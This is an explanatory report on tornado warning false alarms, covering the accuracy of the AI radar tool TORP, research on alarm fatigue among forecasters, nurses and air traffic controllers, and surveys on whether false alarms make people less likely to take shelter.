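Sandmæl and colleagues describe false alarms from bad wind data as one of TORP's biggest weaknesses. A Doppler radar can measure wind only up to a certain speed, and faster winds register as wind blowing the opposite way. Software normally corrects these readings, but when it fails, false inbound speeds can appear beside real outbound ones and look like violent rotation. Severe hail can also corrupt the measurements by reflecting energy that leaks out to the side of the main beam. These errors can fool people too, particularly those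 with less experience reading radar.

Errors in correcting the wind speeds may explain three of TORP's five worst false alarms in one part of the test. However, all three came from strong rotating storms, which a program might misjudge even with perfect data. Stray echoes from the ground are less of a problem. TORP usually gives them a tornado probability under 20%, and forecasters can easily dismiss the rare ones that exceed 50%.

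A model can also fail on storms unlike those in its training data. In the western United States, where TORP does worst, lowering its threshold from 50% to 40% raised detection by ten points, to 27%, and the false alarm ratio by three, to about 88%, or about seven false alarms for every hit. Sandmæl and colleagues still advise a lower threshold there because the program misses so many tornadoes, so a threshold chosen for Oklahoma clearly doesn't suit California.

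Long lines of storms cause a different problem, because wind that meets the radar beam at certain angles can resemble rotation. TORP's false alarm ratio also jumps for storms more than 140 km from the radar, where the beam is wide and high above the ground.

### Earlier warnings and faster radars

Using AI to warn earlier would cause some false alarms, because the evidence is weaker before a tornado forms. People want more notice, and several of the new tools aim to provide it. Suppose that d′ falls from 1.2 to 0.9 when an office tries to warn ten minutes earlier. To keep detecting 70% of tornadoes, under the same 10% assumption, the office would have to accept a false alarm ratio of 82% instead of 76%. The size of this drop in d′ is hypothetical, but d′ normally falls as forecasts reach further ahead.

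Chamberlain and colleagues' figures show that earlier warnings would be most useful for a storm's first or only tornado. They matched 3,991 tornadoes in 75 outbreaks to the storms that produced them. When a storm produced several, forecasters gave advance warning of 68% of the first tornadoes and 85% of the middle ones. When a storm produced only one, they warned of 56%. A storm that has already produced a tornado gives forecasters a good reason to warn again. If a tool prompts them to warn before the first one, they must decide without that evidence, and some of the warnings will be false alarms because the storm never produces a tornado.

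Longer-range forecasts can lead to false alarms that the public never hears about. Pittsburgh's Public Source reports that in May 2024 Nadocast, an AI forecasting model, gave a 3% to 5% chance of tornadoes southwest of Pittsburgh two days ahead. The local NWS forecasters saw nothing worrying in the underlying data and doubted the forecast, but three tornadoes followed, and another six came a week later after a similar forecast. When the same conditions appeared on 29 April 2026, the office had six people on duty instead of the two usual on a quiet day. The air turned out slightly cooler than forecast and there were no tornadoes. The false alarm took up staff time, but nobody took shelter unnecessarily.

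Faster radars could produce more false detections because they scan more often. The current network scans a storm roughly every five minutes, while newer "phased array" radars can scan far more often. Paul Markowski of Penn State told Public Source that a national network of these radars could generate terabytes of data every minute, far more than people could examine, so software would have to analyze much of it.

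Suppose a program has a 2% chance of wrongly flagging a harmless storm on any one scan. Over half an hour, the chance of at least one false detection is 11% with six scans and 45% with 30. This assumes that the errors are independent. In practice, a program that wrongly flags a storm once will probably do so again a minute later, so the increase from more frequent scans would be smaller.

Frequent scans also make it easier to filter out false detections. If the program had to flag the storm on two scans in a row, the chance of a false detection in the 30-scan case would fall to about 1%, again assuming independent errors. Waiting for the second scan would take only a minute with the faster radar, but five with the current one. Whether phased array radar adds false alarms therefore depends a lot on the rule that turns detections into alerts.

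### Where AI could remove false alarms

The most direct way to reduce false alarms without missing more tornadoes is to increase d′, but the increase would have to be large. Under Brooks and Correia's assumption, an office with a d′ of 1.2 that detects 70% of tornadoes would need to raise it to about 1.9 for only half its warnings to be false.

TORP may separate storms that well in its own test. Sandmæl and colleagues report an area under the curve of 0.89, meaning that TORP gives a randomly chosen tornado case a higher probability than a randomly chosen harmless case 89% of the time. If the two groups follow bell curves of equal width, that corresponds to a d′ of about 1.7. A d′ of 1.2 would give an area of 0.80. But TORP's test included many easy cases, whereas the estimate for forecasters covers only storms they had to think about, so the two figures cannot show that TORP is more accurate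 than a person.

Cleaner data could help any method, including human judgement. CIWRO's *AI Tools* (2025), a brief from the University of Oklahoma institute that developed TORP, describes projects that use AI to filter birds, insects and wind turbines out of radar images. No program can detect rotation that passes beneath the radar beam, but Chamberlain and colleagues cite several studies in which better radar coverage near the ground was associated with higher detection and fewer false alarms.

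A model that recognised when a storm had finished producing tornadoes could also remove some false alarms. *Investigating Intra-Storm False Alarm Tornado Warnings During Tornado Outbreaks*, by Bohlmann, Flournoy and Krocak, matched 724 warnings from seven outbreaks to 253 storms. Among the 131 storms that produced a tornado, 46% of false alarms came after the storm's last warned tornado. Forecasters often issued a new warning as the old one expired, perhaps because they could not tell that the storm had finished, or because they did not want to miss another tornado.

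The possible reduction in false alarms is smaller than 46%, because the other 122 storms, which never produced a tornado, accounted for about half of all false alarms. Only about 23% of the total came after a storm's last tornado. Leaving out those 122 storms also makes first warnings look more accurate than they were. On storms that eventually produced a tornado, 30% of first warnings were false. Across all storms, about 64% were false, because every first warning on the other 122 was false.

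Considering the day's weather conditions could also help reduce false alarms. Holiday and colleagues cite research by Krocak and Brooks, who found that warnings were most reliable during the most serious kind of tornado watch and least reliable when no watch was in force. Unlike ProbSevere, TORP does not consider the surrounding air, so the same radar picture gets the same probability on a quiet day as in an outbreak. Sandmæl and colleagues suggest studying how TORP's accuracy varies with these conditions, so that forecasters would know when to put less trust in a 50% probability.

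### What a test on real warnings found

The closest thing to a test of AI on official warnings is the student study in which Holiday and colleagues compared TORP with the warnings issued in 2018. The comparison covered 1,722 of that year's 2,010 warnings. The other 288 had no TORP figure, usually because the rotation was too weak or the radar data was faulty.

Holiday and colleagues then treated TORP as if it had made the decision, at a range of thresholds. At 30%, its probability of detection was about 0.8 and its success ratio about 0.4, compared with about 0.5 and 0.35 for the forecasters' actual decisions. The researchers recommend a threshold between 30% and 40%.

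These figures suggest that TORP would have raised slightly fewer false alarms, but they can't show that it would have caught many more tornadoes. Every storm in the sample already had a warning, so TORP had no chance to miss the tornadoes that forecasters had missed, while the forecasters' 0.5 includes those tornadoes. On the 1,722 storms in the sample, forecasters had by definition warned of every tornado, and TORP at 30% would have missed a fifth of them. Holiday and colleagues also acknowledge that the results can't show whether TORP outperforms the NWS, but their reason is that TORP produces no figure for weakly rotating storms.

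The study's data can show what would have happened if an office had used TORP to veto some of its own warnings. About 600 of the 1,722 warnings (35%) verified, and the other 1,120 or so were false alarms. With a 30% threshold, the office would have avoided about 400 false alarms but cancelled about 120 correct warnings, a little over three false alarms avoided for each correct warning lost. The false alarm ratio would have fallen only from 65% to 60%.

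TORP's advantage over simpler methods was also small. A rule based only on rotation speed, with a threshold of 30 knots, had a probability of detection of about 0.7 and a success ratio of nearly 0.4. But forecasters had probably relied on the same rotation when they chose which storms to warn on, and the sample excluded the weak storms that any method could rule out. This makes every method look less useful than it would across all storms.

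### Has AI changed the official false alarm ratio?

No published study appears to have measured whether AI has changed the false alarm ratio of official warnings. CIWRO's account of forecasters using TORP in real decisions includes no figures for false alarms or missed tornadoes. Jim Kurdzo, who worked on the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's tornado model, told Public Source that meteorologists are still better than any single model. He expects AI to help most when forecasters are watching several dangerous storms and overlook a less obvious one. Flagging those storms would add warnings, some correct and some false.

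Comparing false alarm ratios from before and after an office adopted a tool would not show whether the tool changed them. With around 3,000 warnings a year, chance alone can move a 70% ratio by a percentage point or two, and the number of outbreaks in a given year probably moves it more. NWS staffing has also changed. *Why the US may be unprepared for a deadly storm season* (Dineen, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 staff left NOAA in 2025 through dismissals and buyouts, including dozens of senior NWS meteorologists, and that the government later tried to rehire hundreds of people.

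Missing observations may also affect forecasts. Dineen notes that several weather balloons launched late or not at all on the morning before five tornadoes touched down near Kansas City in April 2026, which may have contributed to a forecast that gave no chance of tornadoes. An NWS spokesperson said there was no evidence that NOAA's weather models had become less accurate. Even so, if the false alarm ratio for 2025 or 2026 differs from earlier years, it will be hard to tell how much of the change came from AI and how much from lost staff, missing observations or a different threshold.

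## How do forecasters, pilots and hospital staff react to alarms that are often wrong?

People who work with unreliable alarms tend to answer fewer of them or answer more slowly, but the size of the effect depends heavily on whether they can check an alarm themselves. Forecasters can check the alarms an AI tool raises. They also see its false alarms before anyone else, and their reaction determines whether the public hears about them.

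### Forecasters and radar programs

Forecasters have a history of ignoring programs that raise too many false alarms. One such program, from the 1990s, marks mesocyclones, the broad areas of rotation inside storms from which many tornadoes form. In 2019, 35 people, including NWS and military forecasters, tested a proposed replacement at the Hazardous Weather Testbed, where NOAA has forecasters try new tools on past and live storms. The overwhelming majority said they did not use the old program at work. Sandmæl, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *The 2021 Hazardous Weather Testbed Experimental Warning Program Radar Convective Applications Experiment*, list three reasons: forecasters distrusted the program because of its false alarms, their training encouraged them to rely on the raw radar data, and the display filled part of the screen with a table they could not move. The survey can't show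 how much the false alarms contributed.

In 2021, 18 forecasters tried TORP at the testbed, in groups of six for a week each. Five had never used the older tornado detection program that TORP would replace, and nine of the other 13 used it rarely or never. All 18 said they would choose TORP over the older program, and 17 said it made them more confident about warning decisions. Asked after each case whether TORP had helped them warn earlier, forecasters said yes 71% of the time, often because its output matched their own judgement, so they didn't wait for one more radar scan.

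The trial had no control group, because the organisers wanted ideas for improving TORP rather than a measurement of its benefits. Measuring them would have meant giving the same storms to forecasters without TORP and comparing the two groups' hits and false alarms. More confident forecasters may warn earlier of real tornadoes, but they may also warn of more storms that never produce one. The organisers also chose participants mainly for their statements about why they wanted to take part, which probably favoured people who like new tools. A week is also too short to show whether forecasters would still trust TORP after a season of false alarms.

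In a simulation of a long line of storms, TORP changed one forecaster's threshold for issuing a warning. The forecaster missed a weak tornado and later saw that TORP had given it a higher probability than the other patches of rotation. When a new patch reached the same range, 40% to 45%, the forecaster issued a warning without waiting for more evidence, 10 to 12 minutes before a tornado formed. The warning was correct, but the forecaster had based the new threshold on a single case, in a range where TORP's probabilities are too high.

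Participants also called TORP's weakest detections false alarms, even though it gave most of them a probability of 20% or less. A 10% chance for a harmless patch is not a mistake, but forecasters still have to look at every icon. The developers added a slider that lets forecasters hide detections below a probability they choose, and most of those who tested it found it sufficient. Many forecasters said they minded false alarms less once they understood which kinds of bad data caused them.

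### Adjusting the software, and trusting it too much

In another series of tests at the same testbed, from 2014 to 2017, software outlined dangerous storms and suggested probabilities. Forecasters could use these as a first guess, adjust them or replace them with their own. *Development of a Human–Machine Mix for Forecasting Severe Convective Events* (Karstens, Correia and colleagues, 2018) describes four levels of automation, which forecasters chose between depending on the situation. The tests had 30 places for forecasters, three of them filled by people returning from earlier years.

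Forecasters used the suggested probabilities more each year, which Karstens and colleagues link to improvements in the software and the guidance. This suggests forecasters will return to automation if it improves, but each year's group had only six to nine forecasters, so differences between the groups could explain some of the rise. An earlier analysis found that the automated probabilities were better calibrated than human forecasts and covered less area where nothing happened, but scored lower on other measures of accuracy.

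In a student paper, Gillespie analysed recordings of forecasters thinking aloud during the 2017 tests. The forecasters predicted tornado formation accurately but were less accurate about whether a tornado would persist. This is consistent with the many real-world false alarms that come after a storm's last tornado.

Forecasters can also trust a program too much. Karstens and colleagues report that many forecasters are wary of automation, partly because forecasters might rely on it instead of doing basic radar analysis. Their usage figures can't show whether forecasters did this, because a forecaster who accepts the software's number may have checked it first.

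Laboratory evidence is clearer. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports four experiments with 256 people in a simulated chemical plant. In the first, 56 students did mental arithmetic while an alarm system inspected containers and showed a red light for a fault or a green light for none. The system caught 80% of faults and wrongly flagged 40% of good containers. Its d′, a measure of how well it told faulty containers from good ones, was 1.09, close to the estimate of 1 to 1.35 for tornado forecasters just before 2012.

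The researchers varied how common faults were, so the share of red lights that signaled a real fault ranged from 10% to 90% across groups. In three of the five groups, between 2% and 14% of green lights hid a fault, and all 35 students in those groups trusted nearly every green light. This was reasonable, since green was usually right and they had no way to check. Forecasters face a similar risk when TORP shows nothing, because some tornadoes fall below its rotation limit. Unlike these students, a forecaster can look at the raw radar. In a second experiment, students could inspect the containers themselves, and they checked green lights more often as green became less reliable. Checking took time, which a forecaster watching five dangerous storms may not have.

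### Learned distrust

People may stop responding to alarms because they learn to distrust the source, receive more alarms than they can attend to, or judge that the odds do not justify a response. These causes call for different remedies.

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz described a series of laboratory experiments in his 1984 book *Cry Wolf: The Psychology of False Alarms*. He threatened volunteers with painful electric shocks and then cancelled the shocks. According to Nautilus, a science magazine, every cancelled threat made the warning system less credible. The threat was personal and frightening, as a tornado is, but the volunteers always knew at once that the alarm had been false.

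Carnation, a town of about 2,000 people in Washington State, lies below a dam. In July 2020, a crew working on the warning system accidentally set off the evacuation siren and a loudspeaker message that the dam had failed. The siren sounded for more than 40 minutes, and people fled. Seven more false alarms followed over the next four years. The mayor told Nautilus that he drove to the evacuation site each time and found that nobody else was coming. One resident who had been terrified the first time said she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real.

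This is strong evidence that distrust can build up outside the laboratory, even when the threat is deadly. But Carnation differs from a town under tornado warnings because all eight alarms were false, and all came from equipment or human error with no storm overhead. Responses also varied. The director of the local senior centre said the false alarms had left her staff better prepared to evacuate.

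Distrust can also arise when little is at stake. In an online experiment led by Katharina Hembach-Stunden and described in Nautilus, people spent points on protection against extreme seasons over ten rounds. Those whose forecasts were prone to false alarms trusted warnings less and spent less than those with more accurate forecasts. Those whose forecasts tended to miss extreme seasons spent more, even when no extreme season was forecast, because they had stopped believing the forecasts.

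### Overload

Hospital staff face the most alarms. For *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time* (2015), Bonafide, Lin and colleagues filmed 36 nurses for 210 hours at a children's hospital. About 87% of vital-sign alarms in intensive care and 99% on the ordinary ward required no action. The researchers then tested whether nurses outside the room took longer to respond to potentially critical alarms when the same patient's monitor had produced more needless alarms in the previous two hours.

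| Needless alarms in the previous two hours | Estimated response time, intensive care | Estimated response time, ward |
|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 2.8 minutes | 7.7 minutes |
| 30–79 | 5.3 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| 80 or more | 8.5 minutes | 15.6 minutes |

The study was too small to adjust for workload or severity of illness, which may also have slowed the nurses' responses. In a larger follow-up, reported in HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms*, nurses took 1.2 minutes to answer an alarm for a potentially lethal heart rhythm and 10.4 minutes to answer others. Response times also rose by 15% with each hour of the shift. The Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, where the researchers work, says nurses answered the alarms that did need action in under a minute on average. The nurses seem to have sorted alarms by likely importance rather than ignoring them all.

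More recent evidence suggests that the number of alarms has a small effect on how quickly staff respond. Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, analysed 396,011 monitor alarms at three Swedish hospitals. Staff typically confirmed a high-severity alarm in 11 seconds and a low-severity one in 132 seconds. High-severity alarms took one second longer to confirm for every 128 extra alarms an hour, and low-severity alarms took one second longer for about every five.

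Drug-safety alerts, which appear on screen when a doctor prescribes, have a worse record. Doctors override between 49% and 96% of them, according to research cited in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017). That study covered 112 doctors and nurse practitioners in and around New York, who typically received more than 4,000 reminders (to offer a vaccine, for example) and about 1,000 drug alerts a year. Overall, they accepted fewer than 1% of the drug alerts.

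Ancker and colleagues used these records to test overload against desensitisation, in which an alert loses its effect as people get used to it. For each extra reminder per appointment, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder, so a 20% acceptance rate would fall to 14% with one more reminder and to about 10% with two. Acceptance also fell as more of the reminders were repeats for the same patient. However, acceptance of newly introduced reminders did not decline steadily over time, and seeing more patients made no difference. The results favour overload, though only six new reminders were suitable for the test of desensitisation. In an earlier study at another institution, the response rate to one alert did decline, from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

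Clinicians may override alerts for reasons other than fatigue. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* (2026), a review, notes that the alert may be a duplicate or the patient a known exception. A doctor who dismisses 95 useless alerts out of 100 and acts on the other five is paying close attention.

### Did fewer alerts restore attention?

Removing useless alerts should help if overload is the cause, but the evidence is mixed. Ancker and colleagues cite one study in which overrides became less common after a hospital dropped irrelevant alerts, but also an influential review that found no relationship between the number of alerts and the share overridden. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes a large academic hospital that had averaged 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them clinically insignificant.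 After the hospital redesigned the system and cut alerts by 75%, doctors accepted more of them.

When a hospital cuts the number of alerts, a higher acceptance rate afterward doesn't show that doctors are paying more attention. Suppose doctors accept 10 alerts out of 100, and the hospital removes 50 that they always rejected. They now accept 10 out of 50, so the rate has doubled although their behavior hasn't changed. A better test would compare responses to the same important alerts before and after the change. The same problem would affect any claim that people respond better to tornado warnings if the evidence is that a higher share of warnings led to sheltering.

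Better evidence comes from a randomised trial, *Applying Clinical Decision Support Design Best Practices*, which compared a carefully redesigned alert recommending beta-blockers (a heart medicine) with a commercial version. Clinicians engaged with 62% of the redesigned alerts and about 28% of the commercial ones. They prescribed the drug after 15 of 106 redesigned alerts and none of the 59 commercial ones. The trial tested the quality of a single alert, not the number of alerts, so it suggests that a more useful alert can get more attention even where doctors override most alerts.

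### Matching response to the odds

In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted them with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were real. About 90% of the students answered a share of the alarms roughly equal to the share that were real, which psychologists call probability matching. The other 10% answered nearly all of the alarms or nearly none.

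When people can't tell which alarms are real, matching the share they answer to the share that are real can be worse than answering every alarm. If 75% of alarms are real and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, answering every alarm gives the right response 75% of the time. Answering a random 75% of them gives the right response only 62.5% of the time, which is the chance of answering a real alarm (0.75 × 0.75) plus the chance of ignoring a false one (0.25 × 0.25).

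The students in Manzey and colleagues' first experiment behaved more strategically. Among the 35 whose alarms were real half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of them, 16 answered some, and three answered nearly all. Students lost as many points for a wrong response as they gained for a right one, so ignoring alarms that were usually false was the best way to earn money, and it left more time for arithmetic. When 30% of alarms were real, about the same as for tornado warnings, the students who answered only some alarms answered 47% of them.

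The cry-wolf effect almost vanished when students could check whether an alarm was real. In the second experiment, 80 students could inspect a container before responding, which took about eight seconds away from their arithmetic. Even when only 10% or 30% of alarms were real, students checked most of them and made the right decision 98% and 95% of the time, respectively. Only two of the 32 students in those groups ignored more than half of the alarms. In a third experiment, checking took about 14 seconds, and the results changed little. Adding another task in the fourth experiment did affect the results, so busy people may benefit less from being able to check.

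Students whose alarms were 90% false kept checking them, while students whose alarms were 90% real usually acted without checking. Ignoring every alarm in the first group or acting on every alarm in the second would have been wrong 10% of the time, with equal penalties. People seem to mind missing a real fault more than responding to a false one, even when the penalties are the same.

Air traffic controllers can also check whether an alert is right. *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined 495 alerts that two aircraft were on course to pass too close together. About 45% were false, ranging from 28% to 58% across control centres. Centres with more false alerts had more alerts that nobody acted on, but there was no evidence that controllers there ignored true alerts or responded to them more slowly. Controllers often changed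 an aircraft's course before the alert appeared, because they could see the conflict coming on their own screens.

Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai (2008) estimated in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* that 62% of conflict alerts, and 91% of warnings that an aircraft was too low, were unnecessary for controllers handling flights between airports. The 62% is higher than the 45%, presumably because an alert about a real conflict is still unnecessary if the controller has already dealt with it.

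Pilots seem to make a trade-off between following alerts and flying well. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007), student pilots did a simulated flying task while an alert system monitored nearby traffic. As the system became more prone to false alarms, the pilots followed its alerts less often and did better at the flying task. Wickens and Colcombe still favoured a system with about four false alarms for every miss, because systems that miss conflicts appeared to have serious drawbacks.

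### How much of this applies to a household?

Households under tornado warnings differ from nurses and controllers in how often they get alarms, how much is at stake and how clearly they learn whether an alarm was right. Overload probably matters least for households because they get few warnings. If an average warning covers 200 square miles, 3,000 warnings a year cover 600,000 square miles in total, about a fifth of the area of the contiguous United States. An average location would be under a warning about once every five years, though a household in a tornado-prone area may get several a year. If AI led forecasters to issue 20% more warnings, a household that now gets three a year would get one more about every 20 months. The nurses and doctors in the overload studies received dozens of alarms in a shift or thousands in a year.

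Tornado warnings reach phones alongside other alerts. Nautilus reports that American authorities sent more than 84,000 Wireless Emergency Alerts in the system's first decade. Jeannette Sutton, who studies disaster warnings at the University at Albany, worries that people who receive too many alerts about missing persons could turn alerts off and then miss a warning of a deadly tornado. If so, too many other alerts could do more harm than extra tornado warnings.

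Learned distrust may be more serious because the Carnation residents developed it after only eight alarms. But they knew that all eight were false. In the chemical-plant experiments, a buzzer sounded for each mistake the students made in practice, and the researchers then told them how reliable the alarms were. Households have far less information because they rarely learn the official outcome of a warning.

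A household would learn little about a change in accuracy from its own warnings, even if it heard the official result of every one. A family that got three warnings a year for five years would have 15 results. With a false alarm ratio of 70%, it should expect four or five warnings to be correct, and with a ratio of 80%, three. But a 70% ratio would still produce three or fewer correct warnings about 30% of the time by chance. If AI made warnings less accurate, people would be more likely to find out from the news or their neighbours than from their own experience.

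The experiments on odds are the hardest to apply to tornado warnings because the result depends on which odds people use. Someone who matched their response to the official record would shelter for about three warnings in ten, but someone who counted only tornadoes that struck their own house would almost never shelter. With the invented but ordinary numbers used earlier, a tornado strikes a given house in roughly one warning out of 800. Learning what people do requires surveys of tornado response.

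In a real warning, the stakes are also far from equal, unlike the points in the laboratory. At odds of 1 in 800, going to the basement is worthwhile for anyone who values the protection at more than 800 times the trouble of sheltering. Many people would value it that highly, because sheltering takes 20 minutes and could save their lives, but the case is weaker for someone who must drive to a shelter at night. If the false alarm ratio rose from 70% to 80%, the odds would lengthen to about 1 in 1,200, which would change the decision only for people who were already close to staying put.

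The cry-wolf effect was weaker when students could check the alarms, and being able to check may also explain why controllers didn't show the effect. Checking might not help households as much. The students' check always gave the right answer within seconds. A family can look at the sky, turn on the television or call a neighbour, but none of these will reliably reveal a tornado hidden by rain or darkness, and they use up some of the few minutes left to reach shelter.

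## Do people who live with many false tornado warnings take shelter less often?

They may, but the two surveys that tested this most directly disagree. Trainor and colleagues interviewed people in 17 American counties between 2008 and 2010 and found that those in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have sheltered from a recent storm. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed about 4,000 people in the Southeast and found that a county's record of false alarms made no detectable difference. Smaller studies also disagree. Almost all of these studies surveyed each person only once, so they can show a correlation between false alarms and behavior but not that false alarms are the cause.

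### How many false alarms do people notice?

Trainor and colleagues asked the 804 people they interviewed to describe a false alarm. The largest group, 41%, described a reasonable warning that didn't come true, such as one for a funnel cloud that never touched down. Another 35% described a warning issued without good reason, and a few of these people suspected a lie. About 7% thought of a siren test or a malfunction, 6% said only that nothing happened, and 9% gave no meaningful answer. The remaining 2% did not believe false alarms exist.

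Two neighbours can therefore live through the same warnings and count different numbers of false alarms. If a funnel cloud stays aloft, the NWS records a false alarm, but someone who reserves the term for baseless warnings would not. Other people count more false alarms than the NWS does. Lim and colleagues cite a study in which southern residents also counted watches and sirens if there was no clear sign of a tornado. Some people also confuse watches with warnings. Ripberger, Krocak and colleagues (2019) report in *Measuring Tornado Warning Reception, Comprehension, and Response in the United States* that the share of people who could tell them apart ranged from 47% in one local study to more than 95% in another.

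Most people interviewed by Trainor and colleagues thought false alarms were uncommon. Asked how frequent they were locally, on a scale from 1 ("never") to 10, 65% answered 1 or 2, although the official false alarm ratio was above 50% in most of the areas. However, the interviews took place within a month of a major storm, usually one that had produced a tornado, so respondents may have been thinking of a recent warning that was correct.

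Lim and colleagues asked people how frequent false alarms were on a scale from 0 to 100, and the average answer was 39. The actual false alarm ratio, the share of warnings that were false, averaged about 88% in respondents' counties. The researchers conclude that people think warnings are far more accurate than they are, but they asked about the frequency of false alarms, not the share of warnings that were false. Someone who gets one warning every two years, always a false one, could reasonably answer that false alarms are rare.

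The correlations are better evidence that people don't keep track. If they did, respondents in counties with higher ratios should have tended to give higher answers, even if each used the scale in their own way. But the correlation between the official ratio and the answers was only about 0.01 in Lim and colleagues' data. In Trainor and colleagues' data it was 0.075, which accounts for roughly half of one percent of the variation, and it disappeared once they allowed for other factors. Lim and colleagues also asked how accurate tornado alerts were. People who gave higher answers on false alarms should have rated alerts as less accurate, but the two sets of answers were almost unrelated.

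Trust seems to affect how common people think false alarms are more than the actual false alarm rate does. In Trainor and colleagues' survey, people who trusted their local weather providers thought false alarms were less frequent, while those who defined a false alarm as a baseless warning tended to think they were more frequent. Trainor and colleagues' fuller statistical model appears to reverse the result for definitions, and they found the reversal hard to interpret. It may come from how the software labels its output. For the other yes-or-no factors, the same table gives the effect of being in the "no" group (people without children, for instance), so this figure may describe people who did *not* define a false alarm as a baseless warning.

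### Evidence that people shelter less

Trainor and colleagues telephoned households in the weeks after a tornado or tornado warning in their county. They sorted people's responses into three groups: taking shelter, seeking information or protecting property, and doing nothing. They then compared the responses with each county's official false alarm ratio, averaged over three years.

Each extra percentage point in the ratio had a coefficient of −0.049 for sheltering rather than doing nothing. Coefficients in a logistic regression apply to the logarithm of the odds, so a ratio ten points higher multiplies the odds by e^(−0.49), or 0.61. The odds fall by 39%, but the number of people who shelter falls by much less. For example, if 100 people in one county split into 50 who shelter, 35 who seek information or protect property, and 15 who do nothing, the model predicts a split of about 42, 37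 and 21 in a county with a ratio ten points higher.

If an office had used the AI tool TORP to veto some of its own warnings in 2018, its false alarm ratio would have been about five points lower. By the same formula, and with the invented starting figures above, a drop of that size would raise sheltering from 50 people in 100 to roughly 54, if false alarms are the cause.

Other factors seemed to matter more than false alarms. Having no family emergency plan was associated with as large a drop in the odds of sheltering as a 21-point increase in the false alarm ratio. Families who make plans are probably more cautious already, so the plan itself may not explain the whole difference.

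The study's main strength is that it compared official false alarm ratios with what people said they had done a few weeks earlier. Its sample was poor, because only 11% of households responded, all by landline, and 31% of respondents were over 65, compared with 13% of the population in those counties. This makes its estimate of the overall level of sheltering unreliable. It would distort the comparison between counties only if nonrespondents differed from respondents more in some counties than in others.

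The small number of counties is a more serious problem. Everyone in a county has the same official ratio, so the result depends on 17 ratios, however many people took part. The model's fit statistics also imply that the sheltering result used only about 320 of the 804 interviews, presumably because the others had missing answers. People who went through the same storm probably behaved alike, but the published margin of error appears to treat them as independent. If the correlation between responses within a county were 0.1, the margin of error would grow by about two-thirds and the result would still be statistically significant. At 0.2, the margin would roughly double and the result would be borderline.

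Part of the link may also come from how Trainor and colleagues calculated the ratio, because the three years included the year of the storm. Suppose a county had four earlier warnings, three of them false, for a ratio of 75%. If the new storm produced a tornado in the warned area, the ratio would drop to 60%. If it didn't, the ratio would rise to 80%. People are more likely to shelter when there is a real tornado to see, hear or watch on television. Two of the 17 events were false alarms, and those storms could have raised the ratio and reduced sheltering without any cry-wolf effect. Trainor and colleagues urge "significant caution" about the result.

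### Evidence that it makes no difference

Lim and colleagues ran four online surveys in July and August 2016 across 12 southeastern states. About 1,000 of the respondents lived in mobile homes. The researchers used postal codes to match each person to their county's tornado warnings over the previous five years, about 13 on average.

The official ratio did not predict whether people had acted. Lim and colleagues analysed the surveys in two pairs. In one pair, a ratio ten points higher was associated with about 6% higher odds of acting (95% range: 3% lower to 15% higher). In the other, the odds were about 3% higher (6% lower to 13% higher). Both ranges rule out a 39% fall. If the earlier result applied in the Southeast and both teams had measured the same thing, Lim and colleagues should have detected it.

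They measured different things, though. Lim and colleagues asked whether people had acted after a watch or warning about a past tornado, apparently with no limit on how long ago, and they counted collecting supplies as acting. Including watches, old memories and minor preparations would hide part of any real effect on sheltering. False alarm rates also varied little between counties. About 30% of respondents lived in counties where every tornado warning in the five years had been false, and a resident is unlikely to notice the difference between a false alarm rate of 88% and one of 100%.

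Surprisingly, people who thought false alarms were more frequent were slightly more likely to have acted. Ten extra points on the 0-to-100 scale went with about 8% higher odds of acting, and ten extra points for perceived accuracy went with roughly 15% to 18% higher odds. People who pay closer attention to the weather may both notice more false alarms and respond more. Or acting may make false alarms easier to remember, since a person who spent half an hour in a closet for nothing will remember it better than someone who slept through the warning. Some respondents may also give high answers to every question. None of these explanations implies that false alarms encourage people to shelter.

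Lim and colleagues also asked what people thought they would do after a false alarm. About 58% agreed that they would be more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions. But 55% said they would be more likely to seek additional information before deciding whether to act, 44% to be more critical of future warnings, and 38% to second-guess them. At least 13% must have said they would be more likely both to follow directions and to seek additional information first. For those people, false alarms might delay sheltering without preventing it, and a delay of five minutes matters a lot when most warnings give less than 15 minutes of notice. Neither Lim's nor Trainor's survey analysed how quickly people sheltered.

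People did not seem to resent false alarms. On a five-point scale, respondents rated their relief 1.6 points higher after a false alarm than during a warning, and their gratitude 1.4 points higher. There was no clear difference in anger.

People who took no action could choose several reasons. The most common, chosen by 1,341 people, was that they did not believe the storm was a threat. Previous experience indicated to 868 people that they were not in danger, and 459 did not believe the alert was accurate. Lim and colleagues report these as 33%, 21% and 11% of the people who took no action, but judging by the counts, they seem to have divided by nearly the whole sample, in which case the correct shares would be higher. The answers don't show whether the previous experience involved a false alarm or a tornado that passed by.

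### Trust, and two groups of students

*False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) examined whether warning errors weaken people's response by reducing their trust. People who thought tornado warnings were inaccurate trusted the NWS less, and those who trusted it less were less likely to choose protective action in a hypothetical warning. The researchers also matched survey answers with NWS records and found that impressions of accuracy partly reflected local experience, as well as knowledge and demographic characteristics. A conference abstract with the same title (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2013) describes a September 2012 internet survey of 4,006 people in tornado-prone regions.

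These results fit the cry-wolf explanation at each step from the warning record to people's response, but every link is a correlation, and the last one relies on what people said they would do in a hypothetical warning. Distrust could also lead people to see warnings as less accurate, since someone who distrusts the government for other reasons may judge its warnings harshly. Trainor and colleagues note that the influence probably runs both ways. Ripberger and colleagues also considered missed tornadoes. If misses damage trust too, a tool that reduced false alarms by missing more tornadoes might not make people any more willing to shelter.

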